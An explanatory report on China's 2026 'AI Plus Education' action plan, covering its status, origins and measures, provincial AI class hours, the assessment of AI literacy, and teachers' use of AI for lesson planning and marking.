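# China's "AI Plus Education" action plan of April 2026

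## The plan's text, status and origins

The "AI Plus Education" action plan is a Chinese government policy for bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into every level of education by 2030. Five central bodies issued it in April 2026: the Ministry of Education, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state's planning agency), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Science and Technology, and the National Data Administration. The plan covers teaching AI as a subject, from primary school to courses for working adults. It also covers using AI as a tool to help pupils study, teachers mark homework and officials forecast population changes.

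The Chinese Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026) is dated 2 April. The ministry generated the web version on 8 April and posted it on 10 April, the day of its press conference. Caixin's *China Unveils National 'AI+Education' Plan to Transform Classrooms by 2030* (2026) gives 8 April as the date of issue. The plan's document number is 教科信〔2026〕1号, the first of 2026 in a series whose characters point to the ministry's Department of Science, Technology and Informatization. China Daily's *China aims to build an AI literacy system* (2026) reports that the department's director, Zhou Dawang, presented the plan to the press.

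### Schools, examinations and terms

Chinese children must attend school between the ages of six and 15, normally for six years of primary school and three of junior high school. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translates Chinese policy documents, notes that students must pass an entrance examination, the zhongkao, to continue to senior high school after grade nine. The gaokao comes three years later and governs entry to university. Xinhua, the state news agency, reports in *China's AI classroom revolution takes root* (2026) that basic education, the official name for schooling below university level, has more than 220 million students.

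A large model is an AI system trained on vast amounts of text, and often images, to write, answer questions and summarise. An education large model is one built or adapted for teaching. An AI agent is a program that uses a large model to work through a task in several steps, such as marking a set of homework. AI general education means teaching everyone the basics of AI, as distinct from training specialists. Chinese curricula count teaching time in class hours, each of which is one timetabled lesson.

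AI literacy means understanding what AI is and being able to use it and judge it. The ministry had no official standard for AI literacy when the plan came out. It released one on 30 November 2026, a framework for primary and secondary pupils with 12 indicators grouped under values, knowledge, skills and thinking. A ministry official conceded that the goals of AI literacy had been unclear, according to Global Times' *China's Ministry of Education releases AI literacy framework* (2026). The framework makes AI literacy part of the nationwide assessment of education quality, according to Xinhua's *China incorporates students' AI literacy into education quality assessment* (2026), but the indicators do not yet provide a way to measure it. The ministry leaves the assessment to local authorities and schools, wants them to assess what pupils do and make, and has warned them against turning the indicators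 into another thing to cram for.

### A notice to lower authorities

The State Council, China's cabinet, classes the plan as a notice (通知) in its online policy library. The Chinese original, the Ministry of Education's (教育部) *“人工智能+教育”行动计划* (2026), has a single covering sentence, which issues the plan to its recipients with an instruction to implement it conscientiously. A notice is an administrative instruction from central offices to the offices below them, whereas statutes come from the National People's Congress and its standing committee. This notice creates no offences and gives parents and pupils no rights they could claim.

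The plan depends on localities and schools to carry it out. Its closing part requires them to include "AI + Education" in their development plans, draw up implementation plans that suit their circumstances, and set up demonstrations. The central bodies promise pilots, routine data-based supervision, and publicity for practices they want others to copy. Fujian's education department (福建省教育厅) has already cited the action plan in *关于征集2026年“人工智能+教育”应用场景典型案例的通知* (2026), which asks city bureaus, universities and schools to submit model cases, with the aim of developing a "Fujian experience" that can be used elsewhere.

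Lower levels of government tend to set the numerical requirements. Pupils in Guangzhou have AI lessons because of a city document, *关于深化广州市中小学人工智能与教育融合创新的若干措施（2025-2027年）*, which sets minimum class hours of three a term in grades one and two and one every two weeks in grades three to eight. Guangzhou's education bureau (广州市教育局) based it on a 2024 ministry notice and a Guangdong provincial plan, neither of which set a timetable.

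Inspection is the other way to get provinces to act. In its earlier notice, *Strengthening Artificial Intelligence Education in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2024), the Chinese Ministry of Education told local education departments to include AI teaching in their quality assessments and to assess schools on it regularly. The action plan has only one clause on supervision, with no timetable and no consequence for a province that does little.

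Some provinces had acted well before April 2026. Henan's education department (河南省教育厅) set out its own programme, under almost the same name as the national plan, in *河南省“人工智能+教育”三年行动计划（2025-2027年）* (2025) on 28 March 2025. Beijing's plan for AI in schools dates from July 2025, according to the Australian Government Department of Education. Chen (陈, 2026), in *教育部:智能科学与技术一级学科硕博士授权点已近2000个*, reported that Zhou described the national plan at the April press conference as the product of such early experience, and counted more than 30 pilots across provinces, cities and universities. Much of what officials now present under the action plan's heading therefore predates it and cannot be its effect.

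### The goal for 2030 and the sixteen measures

The five bodies want "deep integration" between AI and education to have "basically taken shape" by 2030. "Basically" is a standard hedge in Chinese planning language that leaves officials considerable room to decide whether they have met the goal. Xinhua's *China moves to bring AI into classrooms as it accelerates digital push* (2026) gives the aim, in official English, as a comprehensive AI education system for all levels of schooling and the broader public. The full text adds that, by the same year, teaching, research and the running of education should have changed systematically, there should be a stock of AI applications that other places can copy, and the Chinese model of "smart education" should rank among the most influential in the world.

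Sixteen numbered measures follow, in four groups.

| Group | No. | Field | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talent and literacy | 1 | Schools | AI courses for all pupils, with class hours in local curricula |
| | 2 | Universities | AI as a foundation course in every discipline; new majors |
| | 3 | Vocational education | Older programmes rebuilt around AI, together with companies |
| | 4 | General public | Open courses, micro-credentials, training for key groups |
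| | 5 | Teachers | A literacy standard, training for all, AI in the teacher qualification examination |
| Integration into education | 6 | Learning | AI study companions, digital student records, aids for special education |
| | 7 | Teaching | AI in lesson preparation, lessons, marking and classroom analysis |
| | 8 | Administration | Forecasts of population and labour demand; AI in examinations and campus security |
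| | 9 | Research | AI agents for science and automated laboratories |
| Infrastructure | 10 | Computing and models | A national computing service, shared data, education large models |
| | 11 | Applications | A smarter national platform, a pilot base, selection of the best agents |
| | 12 | Learning spaces | "Future classrooms", digital textbooks, smart MOOCs (online courses with AI added) |
| Wider support | 13 | Research on AI in education | Social experiments, ethics, long-term investment |
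| | 14 | Working conditions | Technical standards, engineers, mixed funding |
| | 15 | International work | Conferences, shared courses, a part in writing global rules |
| | 16 | Safety | Security standards, review of models, rules for devices in schools |

The national platform in measure 11 is the state's Smart Education platform, a free website and app with courses and tools.

Apart from dates and the name of an existing employment scheme, the "Double Thousand" programme, the plan contains no figures. It does not specify a share of schools, a minimum number of lessons or a sum of money. It contains no penalties, and its only deadline is 2030. The closest it comes to measurable targets is "full coverage" in teacher training and the aim that all university students should master some AI. On funding, it specifies only a mix of sources under government leadership.

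Other Chinese plans set numerical targets. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), one of the two documents on which the action plan rests, aims for uptake of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A sister policy for industry, CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, commits the authorities to selecting 1,000 benchmark enterprises. The action plan may lack such targets partly for a practical reason. In April 2026 the Ministry of Education could hardly promise that a given percentage of pupils would be AI-literate by 2030, since its first indicators of AI literacy were still more than seven months away.

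The English translation also makes the plan sound stricter than it is. CSET's translators use "shall" in nearly every sentence, where the Chinese uses verbs alone, and these vary widely in strength. Some set a task that can be finished, such as 制定 ("formulate") for the teachers' literacy standard. Others don't commit anyone to a result, such as 鼓励 ("encourage"), which occurs ten times, and 探索 ("explore"), which is used for human-machine teaching, in which an AI system takes part in the lesson beside the teacher.

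Most of the measures name no responsible office. The division of labour comes in a few lines at the end, and it runs by branch of government, so that it applies to provincial and city departments as well as to the ministries above them:

- Education departments write the action plans and coordinate the work.
- Development and reform departments handle overall coordination and support construction projects "that meet requirements".
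- Science and technology departments plan research in the key fields.
- Industry and information technology departments, together with the data administrations, provide policy support, promote open-source sharing and see to it that data systems connect.

The Ministry of Education thus carries the plan, while the office with influence over investment has promised support only for projects that qualify.

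### Where the plan came from

Chinese education policy focused on equipment before it turned to AI. Man's *The silicon blackboard* traces this policy back to a ten-year programme for 2011 to 2020 and a second programme from 2018, which paid for broadband, interactive whiteboards and digital textbooks. By 2020 every primary and secondary school was online, according to Xinhua. A year later the ministry announced that all counties had reached the baseline standard for compulsory schooling. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Education Experiment* treats that announcement as the start of the official shift from access to quality. AI suited the new aim because its advocates promised each pupil individual attention, even in a very large school system.

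AI entered education policy through technology policy. The State Council's national AI plan, available in English as DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017), gives "intelligent education" one paragraph among several on public services, alongside medical care and care for the elderly. The instruction to set up AI courses in primary and secondary schools appears separately, under the popularisation of science. The plan gave universities more attention, calling for new AI majors and more places for graduate students, and within a year the ministry followed up with the Chinese Ministry of Education's *AI Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education* (2018). The ministry did not issue a notice for schools until November 2024, when it set the aim of making AI education "basically" universal in them by 2030. The action plan keeps the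 2030 date and extends the aim to everyone else.

China released the Education Powerhouse outline for 2024 to 2035, the master plan for the whole sector, in January 2025. Its one item on AI includes, in CSET's translation, digital literacy standards for teachers and students, large models for education, and evaluation using big data. That spring, nine departments issued guidelines that put the national platform at the centre of the system, according to Wuhan University's *China issues guidelines to accelerate education digitalization* (2025).

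The wording of the 2030 goal can be traced to a speech Xi Jinping gave on 25 April 2025 to the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body. He said China must promote AI education at all stages of study and AI literacy education for the whole of society, according to Xinhua's official summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Four months later the State Council put both aims into its "AI+" opinions, the policy for spreading AI through the whole economy. Such opinions are formally guidance, but OODA Loop's *China's State Council Issues Strategic Guidance on AI* describes them as "directive roadmaps" that ministries and companies are expected to follow. In January 2026 a national conference on education work called for faster progress on AI general education at all stages, according to 环球网 (Huanqiu, 2026). By April the two aims had become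 the core of the action plan's goal. In the plan's first sentence, the five bodies name the Powerhouse outline and the "AI+" opinions as their authority.

### The State Council's plan of June 2026

Less than three months after the action plan, the State Council (国务院), which ranks above the ministries, included AI teaching in its plan for education from 2026 to 2030, *教育发展“十五五”规划* (2026). The plan is dated 22 June and was published on 29 June, with 23 tasks in five areas, as Xinhua's *China pledges to build strong educational system in 15th Five-Year Plan period* (2026) reported. The State Council addressed it to provincial governments and every ministry, so governors' offices now have their own instructions on AI teaching, which was previously the responsibility mainly of education departments. Neither document is a statute, and in the new plan the State Council treats drafting an education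 code as a separate task.

AI comes up mainly in two places. The fifth task, on pupils' abilities, has one sentence on AI, which calls for advancing AI education at all stages of schooling, raising students' AI literacy, and strengthening their ability to pose and solve problems. The Chinese phrase for AI education at all stages, 人工智能全学段教育, uses the same characters as the action plan's goal. The action plan pairs that goal with general education for the whole of society, which is missing here. The State Council covers lifelong learning in another task but does not mention AI there. It also calls for improvements to the teacher qualification system but leaves out the action plan's AI content for the qualification examination.

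The second passage, among the reforms, orders an "AI + Education" initiative by name. The five bodies had foreseen systematic change in teaching, research and governance, and the State Council added the ideas behind education, and examinations and assessment (考试考核). It is unclear what this means for the zhongkao and gaokao, because the paragraph on reforming them mentions AI only as a technology to explore for evaluation. The second passage also repeats the order for a national pilot base for AI applications in education and adds a line on ethical norms and safety supervision.

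The State Council's higher-ranking plan gives no figures for AI, although it requires at least two hours of physical activity a day for school pupils, more than 100,000 extra undergraduate places at leading universities, and public spending on education above 4% of GDP. It adds a requirement that the Ministry of Education work with other departments to build a standing system for monitoring and evaluating how the whole education plan is carried out. For AI teaching in schools, the indicators of November 2026 are the first official material such a system could use.

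## AI lessons in primary and secondary schools

The first of the sixteen measures makes AI a subject for every pupil but leaves its content and length to local governments. The Chinese Ministry of Education and the other four bodies promise to promote the full inclusion of AI in local curricula and to guide localities in writing curriculum guidelines, which should set aims, content and class hours for each stage of schooling. Chinese timetables consist of national subjects, a smaller local part that provinces and cities fill, and each school's own courses. AI belongs to the local part, so what children learn about it depends a good deal on where they live.

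### Aims for each stage

The aims come from two older documents. In a notice of November 2024, the Chinese Ministry of Education told schools to have younger primary pupils perceive and experience AI, older primary pupils and junior high students understand and apply it, and senior high students do projects with the newest applications. A committee under the ministry added detail on 12 May 2025 with the Guide to AI General Education in Primary and Secondary Schools, according to China Policy's *AI education guidance in elementary and secondary schools*. The Guide sets aims for each stage in cognition, skills, thinking and values. People's Daily's *China issues guidelines to promote AI education in primary and secondary schools* (2025) calls the system "spiraling", a term for curricula that return to the same topics at greater depth.

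Primary pupils start with basic technologies such as voice recognition and image classification, according to Xinhua's *China advances AI curriculum to cover full basic education* (2025). *北京市全域推进人工智能通识教育* (黄超、李建广, 2025) describes a lesson for fifth-graders in the primary division of Ritan Middle School in Beijing. The children made faces at a camera, watched the software sort their expressions into happy, surprised and angry, and learned from the teacher how to use AI safely. Primary pupils also try visual programming, typically by dragging blocks around a screen instead of typing code, according to the Australian Department of Education's *China's approach to AI Education in Schools (Year 1-12)* (2025). A companion guide bars primary pupils from using open-ended content generators on their own.

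In junior high school, the Guide moves on to machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. In a common classroom exercise, pupils photograph hand gestures, label the pictures and train the software on them. They then test it on new pictures, and when it fails they can look for the fault in their own data. Some junior high lessons go less deep, and pupils can finish them without learning how the program works. For example, GMT8 Press' *Shanghai schools are offering AI courses* (2026) reports that eighth-graders at one Shanghai school use AI tools to compose music and learn about voice parts and instruments.

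Senior high students build simple models and combine AI with other subjects. At Ritan, they study how image-recognition algorithms work and then try to write their own programs, such as one that takes attendance by scanning faces. Wen and Zhang (温竞华、章宇璠, 2026) report in *教什么?怎么教?“人工智能+教育”系统推进* that students at the high school attached to Renmin University in Beijing use a large model to simulate screening possible drugs. The Guide's aims for this age are also the most political. Students should consider what generative AI means for national security and examine "AI sovereignty", roughly a country's control over its own AI technology.

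### Class hours in the provinces

Chen and Ning's *Inside China's drive to build an AI-native generation* (2026), a Reuters investigation, found that nearly half of China's provinces and municipalities had binding plans for AI in education. Mainland China has 31 governments at this level, so at most 15 had such plans. The plans also cover much besides lessons, including health monitoring and classroom cameras, and do not always require a fixed number of AI lessons.

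Beijing was the first to introduce AI lessons across a whole provincial-level area. The city issued a work plan in March 2025 and a trial curriculum outline in June. The outline requires at least eight class hours a year on AI awareness, application and ethics, according to *Beijing schools to launch AI classes* (Yang, 2025). Lessons began that September in more than 1,400 schools with 1.83 million pupils, according to *Cultivating Future-Oriented Innovative Talent* (Wu, 2025). Schools may teach AI separately or within existing subjects such as information technology and science. The second option makes the eight-hour requirement hard to check, since a science lesson with some AI content could count towards it.

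Reuters also reports that Beijing plans 100 AI pilot schools. The city's 2024 work plan for AI in education, *北京市教育领域人工智能应用工作方案*, includes pilot demonstration schools to test AI applications and spread them. If the 100 schools are of this kind, their number has little to do with how widely AI is taught as a subject, since every school in Beijing has to teach it.

The Reuters figure for Shanghai, at least 30 hours of AI teaching a year per grade, needs more correction. Stan (2026), in *China wants every pupil AI-literate by 2030, a Reuters investigation finds*, restated it as 30 hours "in every grade". But when the education bureau of Putuo, a Shanghai district, applied the city's curriculum rules in September 2024, in *关于印发落实〈上海市义务教育课程实施办法〉的意见* (2024), its recommended timetable had AI only in grades four and seven, at one lesson a week. In January 2026 GMT8 Press described the same arrangement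 for the whole city, with at least 30 lessons of a local course called "Artificial Intelligence Basics" in each of those two grades. A lesson usually lasts about 40 minutes, so 30 lessons take about 20 hours, and a pupil takes the course twice in nine years. Schools can do more, and the city encourages AI teaching and practice everywhere, including in kindergartens, in 上海市教育委员会's *上海市推进实施人工智能赋能基础教育高质量发展的行动方案（2024-2026年）* (2024).

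These lessons take up a small share of the school year. Shanghai's two terms in 2026–27 last 21 and 19 weeks (上海市教育委员会, 2026). Putuo's fourth-graders have 34 lessons a week and its seventh-graders 36, or roughly 1,360 and 1,440 a year. Thirty AI lessons are just over 2% of the total, and Beijing's eight would be about 0.6%. The true shares are slightly higher because holidays and examinations take up some of the 40 weeks. For comparison, Putuo's primary pupils have eight Chinese lessons every week.

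Over the nine years of compulsory schooling, the order of the two cities changes. Beijing's eight lessons a year add up to 72, against 60 in Shanghai. Several places in the south and east require more than either:

| Place | Minimum | Total for grades 1–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | 30 lessons in grade 4 and 30 in grade 7 | 60 |
| Beijing | 8 a year | 72 |
| Hangzhou | 10 a year | 90 |
| Guangdong province | 6 a year in grades 1–4, 10 in grades 5–6, one every two weeks in junior high | about 104 |
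| Guangzhou | 3 a term in grades 1–2, one every two weeks in grades 3–8 | about 132 |

The totals for Guangdong and its capital, Guangzhou, assume a 40-week school year. The table follows Shenzhen Daily's *Guangdong launches comprehensive plan for AI education in schools* (2025) for the provincial rule, but the Australian Department of Education gives 10 hours a year for all of grades five to nine, which would lower the total to 74. Some schools in the province started well before the rule. The principal of a primary school in Shenzhen told China Daily that all 1,508 of its pupils had had at least one AI lesson a month since 2021.

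Gansu, one of the poorest provinces, and neighbouring Ningxia, both in the north-west, plan to include AI literacy in school entrance examinations by 2027, according to Reuters. That gives schools a strong reason to teach AI, but it does not set a minimum number of lessons. A photograph in Xinhua's *China moves to bring AI into classrooms in digital push* (2026) shows children in Gansu's Zhangxian County at a lecture on AI in their school's computer room in September 2025. Measure 1 calls for more than an occasional lecture, as it requires a course with aims and class hours for each stage.

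### Two schools, their teachers and materials

Beijing New Talent Academy, a private boarding school with more than 2,000 students, charges $39,000 a year. Reuters found that it had designed its own curriculum in AI, robotics and programming and developed a classroom AI model with features from popular Chinese systems. Students program humanoid robots to play football. One student, 13-year-old Peng Gaodi, has used AI to build more than 200 apps, including a platform for handing in homework, and pitches his ideas to investors. The headmaster, Liu Wei, expects only a small minority of students to become AI scientists or engineers and wants the others to use AI as an everyday tool for learning and creating.

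Xinhua's *Chinese schools embrace AI tools, with caveats* (2026) describes Chinese and English lessons at No. 9 Primary School in Shenyang's Hunnan District, where classrooms share a handful of tablets. For a class on the novel *The Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, the teacher had pupils generate pictures of the strategist Zhuge Liang, and they had to discuss his looks, his clothes and the period to get a convincing result. When an image generator mistakenly drew a character called Kitty as a cat, an English teacher used the error as an example of what machines fail to understand. Such a lesson needs one device and an alert teacher, and it trains judgement, which is part of AI literacy. With so few tablets, though, most pupils will get little practice in building or training anything themselves.

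Both schools let reporters visit, so they may be better than most schools of their kind. Ted Mo Chen of ClassIn, a Chinese education technology company, told Reuters that implementation was "all over the place" and that few schools he had visited had integrated AI into the curriculum effectively. His company sells to this market, but he has presumably seen more classrooms than a visiting journalist.

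The ministry expects existing staff to do much of the teaching. Under the 2024 notice, local offices build AI education around the information technology course, with contributions from teachers of science, mathematics and practical subjects. Localities may also recruit specialists, retrain teachers from other subjects, and hire part-timers from universities and companies. Li Yi, the head of Beijing's education commission, told China Daily that the city has formed a team of lecturers from universities, research institutes and technology firms who go into schools. According to the Australian Department of Education, Chinese undergraduates have been able to major in AI education since autumn 2025. The first of them will finish a four-year degree in 2029, only a year before the 2030 deadline.

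The ministry's notice promised guidelines and "popular readers", told publishers of information technology textbooks to produce accompanying digital material, and encouraged localities and schools to develop the rest. It did not commission a single national textbook. Beijing's first batch of materials consisted of 160 sets, each with a video of about 15 minutes, a teaching guide and a task sheet, as Huang and Li report. Because the explanation is on video, a teacher who knows little about AI can still run the lesson. Wen and Zhang count more than 500 schools nationwide that serve as AI education bases.

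### How to tell whether pupils are AI-literate

According to the Reuters investigation, China's government "wants AI literacy to be universal among schoolchildren" by 2030. The official goals are easier to meet. The 2024 notice aims for universal AI education, not AI literacy, and the action plan promises only a "long-term mechanism" for cultivating literacy. Officials could show that they had reached these goals by counting the schools with AI on the timetable. By that count, the city of Beijing reached them in September 2025, but the count doesn't measure what its 1.83 million pupils learned.

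Even coverage figures can be hard to interpret. Li Yi put the "adoption rate of AI" across Beijing's schools at 87.7% at the end of 2025, a few months after every primary and secondary school was supposed to have started AI lessons. He was probably referring to the use of AI tools rather than AI lessons, and including other levels of education. Without a definition, readers can't compare the figure with those from other cities.

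Researchers complained about the lack of a definition before chatbots became popular. Lu, Tang, Song and colleagues (卢宇、汤筱玙、宋佳宸等, 2021), in *智能时代的中小学人工智能教育*, found that school AI courses had vague aims, inconsistent content and jumbled materials, and proposed six core content areas. The ministry's literacy framework of November 2026 provides an official definition. Its four headings are almost the same as those of the 2025 Guide, so schools that followed the Guide will not have to start again. Two weeks before the framework came out, Reuters reported that China had no standard way to measure AI literacy, and it still has none. Selena Guo of the research firm China Policy told Reuters that mature and widely adopted assessment rubrics for schools were "still being built".

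International frameworks divide the subject differently. Mu, Xie and Hu (穆肃、谢琼佳、胡小勇, 2026), in *中小学如何开好人工智能课程*, review several of them:

- UNESCO's framework of 2024 has four dimensions: a human-centred mindset, ethics, techniques and applications, and system design. Pupils advance in each from understanding to applying to creating, so a full test would have to include building something.
- The European Commission and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, published a framework in 2025 with four areas: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it. A test on these lines could ask pupils which parts of a task they would hand over to AI, and why.
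- New Zealand's framework of 2024 lists evaluating AI as a requirement of its own, next to understanding, applying and creating. Here pupils might get a chatbot's answer with an error in it and have to find the error.

The choice between them would affect who counts as literate. Peng, with his 200 apps, would do very well on a test of creating with AI, but the pupils in Shenyang who learned from the Kitty picture might match him at spotting a machine's mistakes. A national percentage of AI-literate pupils would therefore depend partly on how much weight the examiners gave each skill.

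Multiple-choice questions about AI are easy to mark but mostly test vocabulary, and questionnaires in which pupils rate themselves measure confidence. Practical tasks are closer to what the ministry intends, but if each school sets and marks its own, results cannot be compared between schools. The same problem affects the "comprehensive quality evaluation", a record of each pupil's development beyond examination marks, in which the ministry also wants to include AI literacy. The record may be useful to pupils and their teachers, but it cannot be used to assess how well pupils are doing across a province.

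The most promising instrument is the national monitoring of compulsory education, which tests samples of pupils across the country. In 2024 the ministry undertook only to "explore" adding AI literacy to it, but has now added it with the new framework. If the monitors gave the same practical tasks to samples in every province soon and again in 2030, they could measure any change in scores. They would still have to work out how much of the change came from lessons, because many children also learn about AI by using it. A sixth-grader at the Shenyang school, for example, checks her mathematics with the chatbot Doubao. Scores would probably rise by 2030 even in provinces that taught nothing about AI. Provinces with few lessons could serve as a comparison, but Beijing and Shanghai, which started early, are also much richer than Gansu, so simply comparing their scores would not separate the effect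 of lessons from that of wealth.

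## AI in lesson preparation, teaching and homework

Measure 7 of the action plan deals with AI as a tool for teachers. The Chinese Ministry of Education and the other four bodies want teachers to use AI before, during and after lessons to lighten and speed up their work. Most of the measure concerns everyday tasks such as planning, marking and answering pupils' questions, but it also covers software that analyses recorded lessons.

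### Before the lesson

For lesson preparation, the five bodies want software to analyse how pupils are doing, draft teaching materials, improve lesson plans and simulate the lesson in advance. Beijing No. 13 Secondary School uses an AI agent for some of this. Before a maths lesson, the agent analyses several weeks of data on each pupil's class participation, homework and quiz results, according to Xinhua. Within minutes it produces sequences of questions for pupils at different levels and individual homework. Teachers review and refine this material before using it. Liu Zihan, a teacher at the school, told Xinhua that the system can also produce a diagnostic profile of each pupil. Authorities in Beijing's Xicheng District have worked with universities and technology companies to bring such agents into dozens of pilot schools.

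A sequence of questions from Beijing No. 15 High School illustrates what teachers have to review. It appears in *北京市基础教育领域人工智能应用典型案例集* (2025), a casebook of model projects that Beijing's Digital Education Centre compiled with Beijing Normal University. Students first decide whether the function f(x) = x/(1 + |x|) is odd or even, then whether it falls as x increases, and then find its range. Finally, they have to say whether f(x) − kx has three zeros for infinitely many values of k. The earlier answers help show that it does. The function is odd and rises from −1 towards 1, flattening at both ends, so any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 crosses it three times. The teachers had to adjust their request several times to get this sequence, and anyone checking it has to solve the problems and judge whether the steps suit the class.

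AI tools also need information about a particular school to produce lesson plans that suit it. Mo Weihong, who teaches ethics and law at a primary school in Xiangtan, found that a general chatbot's lesson plans did not fit, because her school wanted local legal cases and its own themes for the term. She gave an AI assistant the school's requirements and her old lesson plans, and it produced plans and worksheets she could use, according to Guangming Daily's (光明日报) *让AI成为教师教学的“好助手”* (2026). She has since helped teachers at nearby schools do the same.

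### How software can choose the next question

Bayesian knowledge tracing, a method from the 1990s, is one of the simpler ways to match questions to a pupil. For each skill, such as adding fractions, the program estimates the probability that the pupil knows it and updates the estimate after every answer. The update uses three other numbers. The slip rate is the chance that a pupil who knows the skill gets the answer wrong, and the guess rate is the chance that a pupil who doesn't know it gets the answer right. The learning rate is the chance that a pupil who didn't know the skill learns it while working on the question.

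Suppose the program starts with a probability of 0.4, a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.2, and the pupil answers correctly. There are two ways this could have happened:

- The pupil knows the skill and did not slip: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.
- The pupil does not know the skill and guessed: 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12.

The probability of a correct answer is 0.48, of which 0.36 comes from the case where the pupil knows the skill. After a correct answer, the probability that the pupil knows the skill therefore rises to 0.36/0.48, or 0.75. With a learning rate of 0.1, the program then adds a tenth of the remaining 0.25, which gives 0.775. After a wrong answer, the same calculation would have given about 0.17.

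Programs commonly keep setting questions on a skill until the estimated probability passes 0.95, then move on. In this example, a second correct answer raises the probability to just under 0.95 and a third to about 0.99, so three in a row are enough. The result depends heavily on the guess rate. On a true-or-false question, where the guess rate is 0.5, the first correct answer would have raised the probability only to about 0.55 before allowing for learning.

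Vendors seldom publish the method their software uses to estimate what a pupil has mastered. Xinhua does not name the method used by No. 13's agent. In *打造教师AI助手，教师超级智能体讯飞星光2.0来了*, Zhao (赵, 2026) describes the new version of Sparklight, a teaching assistant from the Chinese technology company iFlytek. Sparklight shows how well each pupil has mastered each exercise, but Zhao does not explain how it calculates this. Teachers can check whether a question is correct and suitable, but without knowing the method they can't check the estimate that led the software to choose it.

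### During the lesson

The five bodies are more cautious about the lesson itself, where they want schools to explore human-machine teaching. In one casebook example, from the Experimental School Affiliated to Beijing Institute of Technology, fourth-graders worked out the quickest way to make tea for a guest. One plan took 14 minutes, and another took 11 because the pupils washed the cups and did other small jobs while the water boiled. Near the end of the lesson, they asked an AI-generated likeness of the mathematician Hua Luogeng about planning. The school counts this conversation among the project's highlights, but the pupils had already compared their plans by moving paper cards on a table.

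Simulation has a clearer use in another of the casebook's projects, in which pupils programmed drones to fly in geometric shapes. To fly a regular pentagon, a drone goes forward 50 centimetres, turns 72 degrees and repeats these steps until it returns to the start. Pupils tested their programs in a simulator, where a wrong angle does no damage, before flying real drones. The batteries lasted only about ten minutes, and 30% of the groups had to break off their test flights. The pupils also had AI comment on their designs. According to their teacher, about 40% of the pupils treated the comments as corrections to copy.

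Teachers can now make simple simulations themselves. At a trade fair in Changsha, iFlytek staff used spoken instructions to have Sparklight build an interactive lesson on a classical poem, *The Old Charcoal Seller*, in which pupils visit the old city of Chang'an. *AI来到教学一线，如何帮助教师轻装上阵？* (People's Daily Overseas Edition [人民日报海外版], 2026) reports that this takes no programming or animation skills. However, this was a sales demonstration, and a teacher still needed to check whether the lesson's depiction of Chang'an was historically accurate.

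AI can also help when a lesson departs from the plan. In *在AI应用中找到备课新节奏*, Li (李, 2026), a primary teacher in Chengdu, recalls a pupil asking how trees survive the winter without leaves. Li had the class look for material on the national platform and discuss the question with an AI system, rather than improvising an answer.

### After the lesson

At Beijing No. 35 High School, programming teacher Dong Yue used to go through every student's code line by line. An AI agent now finds errors within minutes and makes what Dong, quoted by Xinhua, calls the "initial assessment". Code suits automatic marking better than most schoolwork because a computer can run it and compare the result with the correct one. The teacher still makes the final judgement, since this test can't establish whether a working program is clumsy or copied, or whether a failed one contains a good idea.

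An American trial suggests how much time this kind of tool might save. *This AI Tool Cut One Teacher's Grading Time in Half* (Klein, 2024) reports that Aimee Knaus, a computer science teacher in Wisconsin, usually needed more than two hours to grade a class's coding projects. An AI assistant from the nonprofit Code.org and a Stanford laboratory cut that roughly in half. Twenty teachers tested the tool, but the figure covers only Knaus.

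Chinese schools are buying machines to mark homework done on paper. The teacher feeds in the sheets, and the machine scans and marks them, prints the marks on the originals and analyses the errors. Liang (梁, 2026) reports in *国产大模型加速走进教育一线* that iFlytek's machines have reached more than 3,000 schools and 4.5 million teachers and pupils. The 4.5 million figure is equal to about 2% of the number of pupils in Chinese schools. The company says that its M50 model can mark a class's homework in five minutes, but this is its fastest time and excludes any checking.

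English teachers at a primary school in Putian, in Fujian province, share marking with an AI system. When one pupil wrote, "I want build a robot that can help my grandma water the flowers," the system marked the grammatical error and suggested a correction. The teacher wrote beside it that the girl's grandmother would be proud of her, and that with a "to" the sentence would be perfect. Liang (梁, 2026), in *新学期，教师办公室里多了一台AI新装备*, gives the teacher's comment as an example of work that still needs a person. Educators also told Xinhua that current systems may struggle to judge travel essays and to follow pupils' reasoning in some maths problems. A system that looks mainly at the final answer will not detect that a pupil reached it by a faulty method, and will pass the wrong information to the software that chooses the next exercise.

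The five bodies also want AI to answer pupils' questions and tutor them. Beijing Hongzhi High School uses a writing tutor that suggests material, helps with outlines and comments on drafts. According to the casebook, pupils asked it about 30 questions each in one lesson, which the school counts as a sign of engagement. That is more than one question every minute and a half, which leaves little time for writing. The school admits that some pupils rely on the tutor too much. Yu Shengquan, a professor at Beijing Normal University, warned in Xinhua of a "cognitive short-circuit" if AI takes over tasks that should teach children to think.

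### Claims of saved time

iFlytek's best-known figure comes from Nie Xiaolin, a co-founder and senior vice president of the company. In Xinhua's *China pioneers AI-driven education as world seeks new schooling models* (2026), Nie cites trial data according to which Sparklight saves each teacher four to seven hours a week. Xinhua does not report how many teachers took part, how long the trial lasted, whether there was a comparison group, or whether the hours include the time teachers spent checking the results. Nie also says that lesson preparation became more than 60% more efficient. If that means 60% more lessons prepared per hour, each lesson takes 37.5% less time. If it means 60% less time per lesson, the saving is much larger.

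An earlier claim by iFlytek (2024) concerned unit plans, and schools in Beijing's casebook report savings on similar tasks:

| Reported by | Task | Before | After | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iFlytek | Planning a unit | 2 hours | 25 minutes | 79% |
| Zhongguancun No. 3 Primary School | Preparing a maths lesson | 2–3 hours | 0.5–1 hour | 67–75% |
| Beijing No. 20 High School | Designing a homework assignment | 45 minutes | 25 minutes | 44% |
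| Beijing No. 15 High School | Designing a maths lesson | 2 hours | 1.2 hours | 40% |

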